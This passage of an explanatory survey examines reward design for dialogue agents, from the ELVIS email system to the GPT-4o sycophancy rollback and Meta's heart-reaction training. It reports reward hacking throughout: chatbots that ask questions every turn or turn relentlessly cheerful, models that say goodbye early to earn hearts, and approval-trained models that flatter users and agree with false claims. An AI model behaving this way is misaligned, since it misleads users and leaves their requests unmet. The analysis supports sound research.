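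Rejections have a positive weight, which taken literally means that callers were happier when ELVIS failed to understand them more often, other things being equal. The recognition score already takes rejections into account, so the extra term may just correct for the overlap. Or callers may prefer being told that ELVIS didn't understand them to having it guess wrong. The regression describes past calls, but using it as a reward encourages an agent to produce more of whatever has a positive weight. An agent that could choose when to reject might have raised its score by rejecting speech it had understood. ELVIS couldn't do this because Walker kept its rejection behaviour fixed.

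The completion term has a similar weakness because it records whether callers believed they had finished the task, not whether they had written down the right meeting time. Walker could check their answers, but earlier results had suggested that perceived completion predicted satisfaction better than actual completion did. An agent could therefore earn this part of the reward by giving callers false confidence, although nothing suggests that ELVIS did.

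### An email agent that took the lead

ELVIS had to learn who should lead the call, how to summarise a folder, and what to do when several messages matched a request. When it led, it listed the available commands and asked for one item at a time ("Which sender?"). Under mixed initiative, the alternative, it announced that it had the caller's mail, waited for instructions, and stepped in only if the caller fell silent or it had trouble understanding. In Walker's example, a caller needs four utterances to reach Kim's message when ELVIS leads and two under mixed initiative.

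Walker used the fitted equation to compute a single reward at the end of each recorded call, then used a form of Q-learning to find which choices led to the highest rewards. The best policy was for ELVIS to lead the conversation. When several messages matched, the best choice was to list them and start reading the first one aloud without waiting to be asked. For summaries, it was to give both sender and subject early in a call and only one of them later, but Walker tested a simpler version that always gave only one. Six new callers then made 18 calls to the resulting system.

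| Average per call | ELVIS leads (training) | Mixed initiative (training) | All training calls | Learned policy (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who said they had finished | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Interruptions by the caller | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Caller's turns | 21.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
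| 20 × success − turns (calculated here) | −4.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −7.0 |

Speech recognition has twice the weight of any other term in the reward, and ELVIS recognised callers' speech much more accurately when it told them what to say, which is probably why it learned to direct the dialogue. This strategy suited the speech recognisers of the time and callers who had never used the system. Walker warns that preferences could change with experience, and a regular user might well resent having to name a sender and a subject one at a time.

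The bottom row applies the usual reward of 20 for success and −1 per turn. This reverses the ranking of the two styles, because mixed initiative saves four and a half turns. It also ranks the learned policy below the random one it replaced, even though callers liked the learned policy better. With the same recordings and learning method, a turn penalty of this size would probably have produced an agent that let the caller lead. According to Walker, a reward for completion alone would not have separated the styles, since callers could finish the tasks with any of them.

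Satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) and based on only six callers. The fitted equation explains little of the rise. Only completion improved. Recognition and rejections did not change, and interruptions, which have a negative weight in the equation, doubled, perhaps because callers were cutting ELVIS off when it started reading the wrong message. Either the callers liked something that the equation leaves out, or these six rated the system more generously than the first 73.

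### A chatbot rewarded for pleasing its users

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) built a reward for an open-domain chatbot entirely from signs that a conversation was going well. The reward had seven terms with similar weights. To see the effect of each term alone, the researchers also trained separate chatbots on single terms, plus one on the thumbs ratings that users had given. The right-hand column shows how people rated those chatbots, out of 35.

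| Term | What earns reward | Weight in the composite | Rating when trained on this alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive feeling in the user's reply | 0.142 | 15.40 |
| Questions | a question word and a question mark in the agent's reply | 0.157 | 14.71 |
| Words elicited | number of words in the user's reply | 0.148 | 13.70 |
| Change in sentiment | the user's happiest moment comes after the unhappiest | 0.142 | 13.60 |
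| Conversation length | number of turns | 0.120 | 13.57 |
| Manual votes | thumbs-up minus thumbs-down | not included | 13.00 |
| Laughter | each "ha" in the user's reply | 0.153 | 12.98 |
| Similarity | closeness in meaning between the user's message and the reply | 0.138 | 12.43 |

To measure sentiment, the researchers used a model trained on Twitter posts to predict which emoji would accompany a text. The chatbots learned from a fixed collection of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier models, without interacting with anyone during training. Each action was a single word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Ninety paid raters then chatted with the trained chatbots for at least three turns each and scored them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.

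The researchers trained some chatbots on the composite reward alone and others with an added KL penalty for moving away from the original language model. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of its output made no sense, such as "where did you say to me?" The question term had a weight of only 0.157, but its effective weight was much greater because the chatbot could get that reward every turn through its own words, whereas laughter was extremely rare whatever it said.

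The long replies are harder to attribute to the reward, since none of its seven terms rewards the length of the agent's own reply. They may come from the learning method. An agent that can't test its guesses tends to overestimate the value of text it has never seen, a problem Jaques and colleagues identify for the same algorithm. If so, the constant questions were reward hacking, while the long replies and garbled grammar came at least partly from poor learning.

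With the KL penalty, the chatbot wrote plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful. It told one user that it was glad to see them and happy that they were not alone. The reward did not include cheerfulness. The researchers noticed the change after training and then wrote measures for it, counting phrases such as "thanks", "you're right" and "happy for you". Presumably such phrases had drawn friendly replies in the recorded conversations. The chatbot rewarded only for laughter became the most supportive and cheerful, but didn't learn to tell jokes. The one trained to get longer replies became very polite.

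Raters gave the best chatbot with the KL penalty 14.67 points. The one without it got about 10.9, the sum of its five scores, although the total printed in the paper is 11.91. Sentiment alone did slightly better than the full composite, and votes did worse. Jaques and colleagues conclude that reactions in the user's own words are a more practical source of training data than buttons, because users seldom voted even though they were asked to. But each rating has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so most differences between single terms could be due to chance. The question term came second, which suggests that even a measure the agent fully controls can do little harm if a KL penalty keeps the language normal.

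### More positive replies, lower ratings

These comparisons leave out the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning. The 2019 paper mentions in a footnote that training had not improved the ratings. In 2020, Jaques and colleagues reported that the same language model without reinforcement learning scored 18.59, about 4 points more than the best chatbot trained on the composite reward.

Their main experiment that year used a different language model, 45,179 exchanges and 80 raters. The new composite reward had eight terms. It dropped conversation length, which had not matched users' votes, and added penalties for repetition. Raters gave the untrained model 16.03 and the two versions trained with a KL penalty 12.18 and 11.30. Yet both trained versions drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than it did, and the version rated 11.30 drew the most.

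The training succeeded in making people respond more warmly, but they thought less of the conversation. The largest drop was in diversity, from 4.05 to 2.65 and 2.30, and the transcripts contained more repetition. The researchers suspect that, with so little data, the chatbots settled on a narrow range of remarks that people had responded well to. Warm replies are also a weak sign of satisfaction because most people will thank a chatbot that wishes them a great day, whatever they think of its conversation.

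The single-term results also changed. Manual votes scored 14.53 and user sentiment 14.40, so the apparent advantage of sentiment over votes disappeared. The best term was a penalty on the agent's own repetition, at 15.48, still below the untrained model. The worst was a reward for the agent's own cheerfulness. The chatbot trained on it scored 12.05, the lowest of the eight, but drew the most positive reactions from users. A measure that depends on the user's reply can still be gamed, since this agent raised the user's side of the score by being relentlessly cheerful.

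### Sentiment as a variable turn penalty

Sentiment can be less risky when it adjusts a reward that still checks the task. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, trained a bus information agent with 20 points for success, −10 for failure and the usual −1 per turn. In other versions, they replaced the −1 wherever they had an estimate of the caller's mood:

turn reward = −5 × P(negative) − P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

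The reward penalised a turn five times as heavily when the caller was clearly annoyed as when the caller was neutral. In the most successful version, the penalty for repeating a question was 2.5 when no estimate was available, and an interruption added 1. Success rose from 92.4 to 94.3 per cent, and the dialogues became shorter.

Like other satisfaction rewards that arrive on every turn, this one could favour longer conversations. If the caller is otherwise neutral, a turn earns a positive reward once the chance of positive feeling exceeds about 9 per cent. But of the 517 turns that people labelled to train the mood detector, only 10 were positive and 253 were negative. The term therefore worked almost entirely as a penalty for annoying callers, which supports the goal of the task. The experiment used simulated callers whose moods were drawn from recordings of real calls, so it doesn't show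 whether real callers would have been more satisfied.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a satisfaction signal contributed to a failure in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April, and users soon found that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a tendency known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

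OpenAI trains such models with a composite reward, which it says includes signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

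A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes to the reward gives the flattering reply an extra 0.4. With any one change, the frank reply still scores 0.6 higher, so testing that change alone reveals no problem. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher, and training favors it even though the coefficient on the primary signal hasn't changed.

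Outsiders can't check whether this is what happened, because OpenAI did not say what the primary signal was, how any signal was weighted or how much each change contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment. Comparing the old and new versions shows that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, but not whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were responsible.

Memory is a second plausible cause. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, later tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message that called for disagreement or correction. Without any change to the reward, adding the profile made all 14 agree inappropriately more often, by 7 percentage points on average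 and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in the incident.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several worried about its tone. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it. The company went ahead because its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would do well on that check.

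*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter statement from the week of the rollback, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The May post added that sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process and that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers. Neither post says that OpenAI stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or reduced their weight. Long-term satisfaction is also a proxy, and a user who has come to depend on a flattering assistant might score highly on it.

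### How far user approval explains sycophancy

Many researchers had already suspected that training on human approval makes models sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which this happens. Sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the replies that the reward model scores highest, even if the average sycophantic reply scores lower than the average frank one.

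Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with the user half the time. Half of its agreeing replies are clumsy and earn 0, and the other half are eloquent and earn 2. All its frank replies earn 1.1. Agreement earns less on average, 1.0 against 1.1, so a designer who compared only the averages would not expect training to make it more common. With β at 10, the penalty is strong and the share of agreeing replies stays just under 50 per cent. With β at 1, the share rises to 58 per cent, because the weaker penalty lets the policy concentrate on the highest-scoring replies, which are the eloquent agreeing ones.

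Whether real approval data meets this condition depends on who gives the approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. They counted how often the chosen reply agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, and subtracted how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 points in a dataset that Anthropic collected from paid workers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew on annotators in five countries. Much of this preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right.

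The exceptions differed sharply between collections. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People who vote on replies to their own messages may like being told they were right about a quarrel, while annotators in a study of values may like the same flattery less. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat product resemble the first situation. In experiments with simulated feedback, models have learned to single out the users who are easiest to manipulate.

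Other evidence suggests that much sycophancy is present before any training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample replies, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning of a type that normally rewards correct answers rather than approval. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8 per cent of the time before this stage and 93.5 per cent after it.

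Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish adopting a suggested answer from giving way to an objection, which a single score can mix up. All the base models they tested, which had only learned to predict text, shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, "I don't think that's right." After later training, every model gave way more often. Yang and colleagues found that even base models gave way at high rates, possibly because the simulated users in that study supplied arguments and citations as well as objections.

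Neither study trained a model on clicks from live users, so neither contradicts OpenAI's account of its own update. But they make it risky to blame a satisfaction term just because a finished assistant is sycophantic, since the assistant might have been nearly as sycophantic without it.

Removing users from the reward doesn't necessarily help, because a designer can write the same preference into instructions for an automated judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such qualities, the researchers then trained copies of a small model with a judge that either emphasised or suppressed the quality. In all 20 cases, inappropriate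 agreement was more common after training with the emphasising judge than with the suppressing one, by 3 percentage points on average and 6 for supportiveness. The researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and with 20 picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

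## Closing or answering too early

Premature closure means ending a conversation, or committing to an answer, before the agent has established or met the user's need. A restaurant booking agent closes too early when it says goodbye to a caller who still has no table. A chat assistant answers too early when it writes a finished program before the user has explained what the program should do. A turn penalty can encourage both, but the best-documented case of unwanted goodbyes occurred without one, when Meta rewarded a chatbot for heart reactions.

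### Short, polite or premature

Dialogues can get shorter while an agent gets better at its task. In *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, Liu and Lane (2017) trained a restaurant agent and a simulated user together. Success rose from 35.3 to 61.1 per cent, while successful dialogues shortened from 6.46 turns to 5.12. The reward for each turn was how much closer the agent's record of the user's goal came to the real goal, so the agent would have lost reward by stopping before it understood the request. Some of the reduction in turns may have come from the simulated user, which was also learning and could have put more information into each message. With a different learning algorithm, success reached 64.7 per cent and successful dialogues took 6.71 turns. To detect premature closure, a researcher would also need to know how long the failed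 dialogues lasted and why they ended.

A goodbye is appropriate when the user has shown that they are finished. The reward in *Dialogue Strategy Adaptation to New Action Sets Using Multi-dimensional Modelling* (2022) encouraged social remarks only when the user had prompted them. The agent lost 1 point per turn, but it lost 5 if it ignored a user's thanks or made an unprompted social remark. It therefore scored higher by taking a turn to say "you're welcome" than by ignoring the thanks.

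Refusing a request is premature closure if one more detail would make the request acceptable and the system doesn't ask for it. A refusal that more information would not change, such as refusing to help someone poison a neighbour, is not premature. Telling the user "I can't answer that yet" is not closure, because it leaves the request open.

A reply of only "ok" is harder to judge. If the agent has just given a phone number, the user has probably written it down, and a goodbye fits. If the agent has just offered to explain something, the user is accepting the offer, and a goodbye ends the conversation before the explanation. If the agent has already said goodbye, the user may just be going along with it. An evaluator therefore has to check the earlier turns for an open request before deciding whether the agent closed too early.

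Provisional answers are also difficult to classify. Suppose an assistant writes "assuming you're cooking for two, use 200 grams of rice" and the user then mentions four guests. The assistant has committed itself to the answer only if it doesn't change the amount. The effect of an unwanted goodbye also depends on the medium, because a chat user can keep typing but a caller who is cut off has to call again.

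### An agent that has never seen success

In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) trained agents to book film tickets for simulated users. An agent gained 40 points for a suitable booking, and lost 10 for a failure and 1 for each turn. It had 39 possible actions, one of which was to close the conversation. An agent that explored at random never made a successful booking in thousands of attempts, because it had to find a long series of suitable actions before it received the 40 points.

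A learner that has never succeeded has only failures to learn from. Without discounting, a failure after T turns is worth −10 − T, so a one-turn failure scores −11 and a 20-turn failure scores −30. Because these scores vary only with the number of turns, the learner should come to prefer whatever ends the call soonest. If the closing action ends the call immediately, it is the best choice the learner knows of.

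Discounting shrinks a late deduction, but rarely by enough to make prolonging a failed call worthwhile. Adding a turn to a failed call of T turns changes its return by γ^(T−1) × (10 − 11γ), which is negative for any discount factor γ above about 0.91, including the usual 0.99.

The preference for closing may take a while to appear. If the learner's estimates start near zero, it rates any untried action above one that led to −11, so it tries the untried actions first. It settles on closing only if none of them leads to a booking.

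The reward does not favour giving up, since even a ten-turn call scores better on average than an immediate goodbye if its chance of success is above 18 per cent. Hanging up would therefore be a result of poor learning, but the turn penalty is what would lead a poor learner to prefer short failures. With neither the penalty nor discounting, every failure would score −10 and the learner would have no reason to prefer a short one.

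Lipton and colleagues addressed this by filling the agent's memory with 100 dialogues from a crude rule-based agent that succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time, so that it had some successes to learn from. None of the learning methods succeeded even once without these examples. With them, ordinary deep Q-learning reached a success rate of 26.9 per cent and the best new method 50.3 per cent. Even one successful dialogue in memory could be enough for learning to start. Agents that started with 1,000 examples learned quickly but ended up performing worse than those that started with 100.

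Lipton and colleagues do not report any agent hanging up early or give the length of the dialogues, but their averages allow a rough estimate. For the ordinary Q-learning agent, success and failure alone would average 40 × 0.269 − 10 × 0.731, or about 3.5 points per call, but the average reward was 0.9. If that reward is a plain sum, the turn penalties took off about 2.6 points, so the average call lasted about 2.6 turns. Because 73 per cent of calls failed, the failed ones can't have averaged more than about 3.6 turns. This is an inference, and it doesn't show who ended the calls or why. The agent may have hung up, or it may have booked the wrong film before asking enough.

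Other early work offers no stronger evidence. Levin and colleagues show only by calculation that their day-and-month system can close too early, and *WeaSuL* mentions the risk without measuring it. No study seems to have directly measured a booking agent that learned to end conversations too early because of its turn penalty.

### Interviews that break off

In *Dialogue Telemetry*, Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2026) trained an agent to interview a simulated witness about a missing person. The agent had to cover eight topics, including the person's last known location and medical needs. It received a small penalty for each question and 10 points for completing all eight topics. Each interview ended after at most 25 turns.

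In one condition, the interview also stopped if the agent kept asking about the same topic and learned little from the answers, as a frustrated witness might walk away. The agent had no action for ending the interview, but it could end it early by repeating itself. A score called the stalling index measured this repetition.

In one experiment, two agents could both see the stalling index, but only one lost reward when the index rose. The agents differed only in their reward, so differences in their performance can be attributed to this penalty. When repetition could end the interview, the agent with the penalty improved steadily, while the other learned almost nothing in 50,000 training steps. When repetition could not end the interview, the agent without the penalty did better, apparently because the penalty made the other too cautious in its questioning. Each result came from 25 training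 runs.

Panagopoulos and colleagues conclude that agents need an explicit penalty to learn not to break off the interview. One possible reason is the same arithmetic that applies to the film-booking agent. An interviewer that has never completed all eight topics loses reward with every question and gains none, so it loses least by failing early. This is an inference, and testing it would require the interview lengths, which the researchers did not report.

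The paper names healthcare intake as another possible use, but the experiment provides little evidence about medical-consultation agents. Such an agent would also have to decide when to name a diagnosis. If it gave a hasty diagnosis on the last permitted turn, the cause might be the turn limit rather than its own policy. Giving the same agent more turns would help distinguish these causes. If it still stopped asking questions at the same point, the limit would not be the reason.

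### Hearts for saying goodbye

Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a reply and give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used hearts as a proxy for satisfaction, partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies received one, so they trained the model on a million examples in which 10 per cent had hearts.

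They then trained three versions of the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3. The reward for all three put a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 on a safety reward model, and included a KL penalty. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned real users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million messages.

| | No hearts | Moderate | Aggressive |
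|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The reward led people to give 28 per cent more hearts, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The model also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. But both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies, and they said "bye" far more often.

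Some of these goodbyes were premature. One user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish several times, and the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye when it could have asked what they meant. After it wished a user a good rest of their Saturday and the user answered only "ok," it said "Bye!" again.

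This happened because users in the training data often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. By then, the user had presumably got what they came for, so the heart may have been a response to the earlier help rather than to the farewell. The reward model learned that farewells predict hearts, and the chatbot then said goodbye before it had helped the user.

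The experiment gives good evidence that the weight on hearts caused the increase in goodbyes, because the three versions differed only in that weight. Saving turns played no part, since the reward contained no turn penalty. The model also didn't simply learn to write less, as the length of its replies changed by only 1 or 2 per cent. Refusals don't explain the increase either, because wrongful refusals fell slightly.

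Counting the word "bye" is still a crude measure of premature closure. Some of those replies were proper goodbyes, and the model may sometimes have written "bye" where it would previously have written "take care". Han and colleagues don't report how many goodbyes left a request unanswered, so it is unclear how much harm was done.

The moderate version's rate of "bye" almost tripled, and its follow-up questions dropped by about as much as the aggressive version's. The paper generously describes the moderate version as showing no visible reward hacking, because it found no repeated goodbyes like those of the aggressive version. A designer who looked only for absurd transcripts would have missed most of the change.

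The goodbyes also contributed little to the rise in hearts. If replies with "bye" have a 0.2 per cent chance of getting a heart, compared with 0.1 per cent for the average reply, then 2.1 more goodbyes per 100 replies would add about 0.002 percentage points, or around 7 per cent of the observed 0.028-point rise. This rough estimate optimistically assumes that the added goodbyes were as popular as the old ones. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

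Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score meanwhile fell by 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the training method doesn't fix where zero lies. The gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions is more informative. Under the formula that converts reward gaps into preferences, annotators would prefer the more helpful of two replies separated by that gap about 56 per cent of the time. Part of the decline may have occurred because adding a weight of 0.3 to a total of 1 reduces helpfulness from 70 to 54 per cent of the total weight, even though its coefficient stays at 0.7.

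The researchers suggest that a future version should reward predicted hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough. With a weighted sum, an unhelpful goodbye can still score well if it is predicted to earn enough hearts. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, provided that the helpfulness model gives premature goodbyes low scores. Satisfaction signals don't always shorten conversations, and an experiment at Google produced longer ones.

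### Answering before the facts are in

Chat assistants more often close a conversation too early by answering before they have all the details. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured the effect by splitting each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then reveals at most one fact per turn.

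Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, they did 39 per cent worse when the instructions came in pieces over several turns than when they came complete. When the models received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so little of the information they needed was lost in splitting the instructions.

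In four of the six tasks, the models usually attempted an answer on the first turn. The other two, programming and arithmetic, had enough variation to compare early and late answers. Conversations with a first attempt in the first fifth of the exchange scored 30.9 out of 100 on average. The average rose to 51.7 when the first attempt came around the middle and to 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Models that answered early scored lower even though the simulation counted a correct answer at any turn, which gave them more chances to be right.

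The experiment didn't control when the models answered, so this comparison can't show that waiting caused the better scores. A model might wait longer on problems it is better at solving. The pattern is also less uniform than Laban and Hayashi claim. OLMo 2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored lower when they waited until the last fifth than when they answered in the fifth before it.

Another of their tests gives better evidence that a bad start does lasting damage. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 with split instructions, 76.6 when the user ended the conversation by repeating every piece, and 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a fresh conversation. The last two conditions contain the same facts, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier turns, which include the model's own wrong answers.

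Newer models have the same problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test on four tasks, giving the pieces of each instruction in a natural order. GPT-5.2 fell from a reported 92.7 per cent with complete instructions to 48.5 with instructions in pieces (its four scores for complete instructions average 91.1). DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before replying, fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

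Liu and colleagues argue that answering early is a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. This is plausible, but they did not vary the training to test it. They also argue that better training can't close the gap because the user's messages leave out necessary information. That may be true of the first few turns, but the user has supplied all of it by the end of the test. GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6 when a second model rewrote the whole conversation as one clear request, which suggests that the conversation already contained much of the necessary information.

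### Whether the reward discourages questions

Preference training seems to make assistants less likely to ask for information they lack. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examined grounding acts, such as clarifying questions, that help two speakers check that they understand each other. Preference training reduced these acts in every base model and with every training algorithm in the study.

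The training data may be one reason. In UltraFeedback, a collection of paired replies, 13.8 per cent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. A model trained on these pairs would learn to slightly disfavour questions. This difference doesn't prove that the questions caused the rejections, since replies with questions may have been worse in other ways. Comparing models before and after preference training does suggest that this stage is a cause, but it doesn't show which quality of the preferred replies was responsible.

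*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the reward's effect. The researchers trained small Qwen models on mathematics and programming problems that arrived in pieces. In most conversations, the model received all the pieces and earned 1 point if its final answer was correct. In the rest, the researchers withheld some pieces, and the model earned 1 point for saying that it couldn't answer. They varied the share of conversations with withheld pieces.

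The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. The middle column shows its accuracy with split instructions as a percentage of its accuracy when it received the same pieces all at once. The last column shows how often it detected that it lacked the information to answer.

| Conversations that reward abstaining | Accuracy kept | Abstained when information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
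| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model abstain less often than before training, even without a turn penalty. The reward counted only the last reply, so an early guess earned nothing directly. But the model couldn't predict which turn would be last, and abstaining on that turn always scored 0, so it was safer to attempt an answer every time.

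The 10 per cent setting changed both the conversations and the reward, but the training algorithm makes it easier to attribute the effect to the reward. The algorithm compares four attempts at the same conversation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the reward counted only correct answers, nearly every attempt at an unanswerable conversation would score 0, and the model would have nothing to learn from the comparison. The incomplete conversations could change the model's behaviour only because abstaining in them earned a point.

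The bottom rows show the opposite failure, which Li and colleagues attribute to abstaining being much easier to learn than solving problems. Before training, the model solved about 35 per cent of the split problems. If a share m of conversations reward abstaining, a model that always abstains earns an average reward of m, and one that always answers earns 0.35 × (1 − m). Always abstaining therefore earns more once m exceeds about 26 per cent. In the table, accuracy starts to drop sharply when m is between 20 and 30 per cent. This threshold would be higher for a better problem-solver, so the right share depends on the model's ability as well as the designer's wishes.

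The larger Qwen3-8B also improved. The share of accuracy it kept rose from 62.6 to 75.1 per cent, and its abstention rate rose from 33.5 to 73.4 per cent. Imitation made the same model more cautious but no better at completing the task. When Li and colleagues trained it to copy replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, its abstention rate rose to 49.0 per cent, but the share of accuracy it kept barely changed, at 62.7 per cent.

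Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found something similar with clarifying questions. They left four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters unchanged and added a detector that checked each model's internal activity for signs that information was missing. When the detector fired, the model had to ask a question, which a simulated user then answered. The detector was right 74 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 58 per cent for random interruptions.

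Yet the models did not reliably complete more tasks than when they answered as usual. Replacing the detector with one that was always right about whether information was missing changed the success rate by no more than 8 percentage points. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining difficulty lies in using the user's clarification, and Li and colleagues' table is consistent with this. Training on correct answers alone made the small Qwen model abstain less often, but it still kept more of its accuracy, presumably because it had become better at combining the pieces of information. Rewarding questions may therefore produce an assistant that asks at the right moment but uses the reply poorly.

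## Which role the agent takes in the conversation

A conversational role is a stable division between agent and user of the work of proposing, asking, accepting, informing and closing. An agent that asks for missing details leaves different work to the user than one that guesses. Suppose a student tells a shop's chat agent, "I need a laptop for college." The agent could reply in at least three roles.

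| Role | The agent's reply | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | "What will you study, and how much can you spend?" | The student supplies facts and the agent picks a laptop |
| Adviser | "Get a light one, because you'll carry it all day." | The student accepts the suggestion or objects |
| Order-taker | "Which model would you like?" | The student picks a laptop and the agent processes the order |

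Initiative is narrower than role because it concerns only who controls the next topic. The interviewer and the order-taker both have the initiative, since each asks the student a question, but only the interviewer then chooses the laptop. Persona is the character and tone the agent presents. Any of the three replies could be warm, curt or full of jokes without changing who chooses the laptop.

A reward can change one aspect of an agent's behavior, such as its initiative or persona, and leave the others alone. Walker's email agent learned to take the initiative, while the chatbots from Jaques and colleagues and from Meta became more cheerful, which is mainly a change of persona. Advisers also ask questions, so a single reply seldom shows which role the agent has taken. A researcher has to count moves over whole conversations.

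### Two agents furnish a room

English and Heeman (2005), in *Learning Mixed Initiative Dialog Strategies By Using Reinforcement Learning On Both Conversants*, gave two agents a task that either could lead. The agents had to agree on five pieces of furniture for a room. Both knew the colour, type and point value of every item, but each had private preferences, such as wanting a lamp if the room had a red couch. Solution quality was the total value of the five items minus a deduction for each violated preference, whichever agent held it.

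Either agent could propose an item, accept the other's proposal, reject it, inform the other of preferences that the proposal violated, or release the turn. Each chose its move based on five yes-or-no facts, such as whether a proposal was pending and whether it knew of a better item. The agents learned when to propose an item, but a fixed procedure picked which one.

At the end of each dialogue, both agents received the same reward:

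reward = w1 × solution quality − w2 × dialogue length

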